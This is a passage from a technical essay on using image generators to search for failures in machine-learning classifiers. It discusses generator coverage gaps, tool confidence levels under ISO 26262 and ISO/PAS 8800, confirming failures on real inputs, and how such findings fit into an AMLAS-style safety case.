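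The size of the error is also hard to interpret. The paper gives 0.116 as the average error between two random CelebA photographs. If the reconstruction error used the same scale, a random photograph would usually match the original better than the reconstruction did. That is unlikely because the reconstruction preserved the pose and background. The researchers probably used different pixel scales, so comparing 0.251 with 0.026 is safer.

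The 128 faces were chosen for being extreme, so the result doesn't show what share of ordinary faces the generator misses. But a risk argument has to cover unusual faces too. Asperti and Tonelli conclude that StyleGAN favours standard faces over those with defects or oddities. For example, an eyeglasses classifier might mistake an eye patch for glasses. If the generator never produces eye patches, a search through all its style channels will not find this failure. A search that finds no failures is therefore not evidence that the classifier handles inputs the generator can't produce.

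Let $g$ be the share of inputs in use that the generator can produce, $R_G$ the failure rate on those inputs, and $R_0$ the failure rate on the rest. Then

$$R=g\,R_G+(1-g)\,R_0.$$

If the generator covers 98% of inputs and the system fails on 0.1% of those, the overall failure rate could be between about 0.1% and 2.1%.

A tester can estimate $g$ by trying to reconstruct a random sample of photographs the system received in use. If 20 of 500 reconstructions show a visibly different face, about 4% of inputs may lie outside the generator's range, give or take 2 percentage points. The tester can run the system on those 20 photographs directly and look for what they have in common. Even a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the generator has a latent direction for every feature in the picture.

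Adding a second generator may help less than expected. Asperti and Tonelli found that a linear map can translate codes between the latent spaces of different VAEs and GANs while preserving most of the information. They infer that the organisation of a latent space depends mainly on the training data and much less on the type of generator. A second generator trained on the same photographs could therefore have the same gaps.

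The system under test may share these gaps. If the developers trained both the classifier and the generator on photographs without eye patches, the classifier has had no chance to learn about them and the generator cannot reveal the problem. A generator trained on different photographs would provide a more independent test.

### Confidence in the generator as a test tool

Part 8 of ISO 26262 gives engineers a procedure for deciding how far to trust a software tool. They first ask whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected. If it could, they judge how likely they would be to notice or prevent the malfunction. They then use these answers to assign the tool one of three tool confidence levels. A tool at the lowest level needs no qualification, while the other two levels require evidence, for example from validating the tool.

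A generator used for testing can create a false alarm, such as a digit that nobody could read, or miss a fault because it can't draw the relevant feature. People who inspect the failing images will notice most of the false alarms, but a missed fault will probably go unnoticed because it leaves no image to inspect.

The level therefore depends on how the developers use the generator. If they skip other tests because a search found no failures, the generator would probably need the highest level. If they use it only to add hazards to their list and still run all the other tests, a missed fault leaves the argument no weaker than without the generator, so they could argue for the lowest level.

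ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in tools that support the AI safety lifecycle, but ISO states in the scope that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. Generators and the vision-language model that labels the edits in Detect are such tools, so users have to make their own case for trusting them.

Planted faults can provide some of the evidence. If a search finds 29 out of 29 independently planted faults, the tester can be 95% confident that the search would find at least 90% of faults of the same kind, because $0.9^{29}\approx0.047$. The result may not apply to other kinds of fault. In the study by Dunn and colleagues, for instance, the success rate varied widely between features. The tester must also repeat the validation after retraining the generator.

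### Confirming failures on real inputs

Developers can use the generator to decide which real inputs to examine, rather than rely on failure rates from generated images. If the classifier often misreads generated thick digits, they can collect 200 thick digits from the hospital and have people label them. If the classifier misreads 18 of these, its failure rate on real thick digits is about 9%, and probably between 5% and 14%. If it misreads only one, the generated failures may have come from artefacts, or the generated strokes may have been thicker than any in the hospital's digits.

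AMLAS gives two examples of similar follow-up work. In the first, developers find that a model fails more often on images with bright sunlight, which may lead them to collect more such images. In the second, a network that predicts stopping distance is safe at all tested values except three, and the testers may need more data around those three to find the exact conditions that cause the failures.

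If developers add simulated data, AMLAS also requires them to identify the gaps between the simulation and reality and to show that these gaps don't matter for safety. The gap mattered in the SEDE experiments, where one head-pose network did far worse on real photographs than on random simulated faces.

Developers can't always confirm a failure with real data. AMLAS, for example, mentions a child running in front of a fast car as a case where gathering data is impracticable. In such cases, the risk argument should state the assumption that the system reacts to the generated scene as it would to a real one, so that reviewers can judge that assumption.

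A good failure report can also reduce the number of labels needed for real testing. Suppose the hospital can afford to label 1,000 digits to estimate the overall failure rate. With 1,000 random digits and a true rate of 2.4%, the standard error is 0.48 percentage points. If it instead labels about 515 thick digits and 485 others, both chosen at random, and weights the two failure rates by 20% and 80%, the standard error falls to 0.37 points. A purely random sample would need about 1,730 digits to match that precision.

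A failure rate estimated from a random sample of the hospital's thick digits is unbiased even if smeared ink is the real cause of the failures, because smeared digits appear in the sample, on average, as often as they do among all the hospital's thick digits. An estimate made by reweighting the failure rates of generated digits can be biased, because the generated thick digits may be smeared more or less often than the hospital's.

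### Discovery, rates and completeness in a safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case, following AMLAS, for a machine learning component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The main claim of its verification argument is that the model meets all its safety requirements. The supporting claims are that the verification was independent of development and that the test results meet the requirements. The argument relies on tests because formal methods are less mature for models as complex as YOLOv5, the detector used here.

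In a safety case structured like this one, a feature-level failure report could be used to challenge the claim about test results. Suppose the developers of a similar system receive a report that their detector misses pedestrians with umbrellas, and photographs confirm it. They then have to repair the detector, restrict its use, or show that the system meets its requirements despite these failures.

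The reports are most useful in a risk argument for finding such challenges. A single real failure disproves the claim that a classifier reads every legible digit, regardless of gaps in the generator or how the tester found the failure. A false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. The search can also suggest combinations of conditions that ordinary test data rarely contain. AMLAS gives the example of a car with its high beams on in fog and rain, on an icy road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side.

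A single failure usually neither proves nor disproves a claim that the failure rate is below a limit. Reweighted results from generated images aren't much better unless someone has confirmed the rates on real inputs. In the hospital example, the same results for thick and other digits were compatible with true failure rates of 1.4%, 2.4% and 4.64%, depending on slant and smeared ink. More tests with the same generator would not have distinguished between these cases.

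Claims that the list of hazards is complete are even harder to support. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which allow more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete. For the hospital, such a model might list the pen, the paper, the writing speed and the scanner as causes of variation in the digits. Testers could compare these causes with the generator's named features. A cause with no matching feature would suggest a possible gap in the generator, while the causal model may be incomplete if an influential feature has no matching cause.

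Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain because systems and their environments are so complex, and they advise revising the argument repeatedly. To find out whether it needs revising, hospital staff can check a random sample of 1,000 digits after the classifier goes into use. If the failure rates and weights in the argument are right, about 24 of these digits will be misread, and about 20 of those will be thick. If only 12 of the 24 are thick, the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and the developers should check whether the other 12 share a condition missing from their list.
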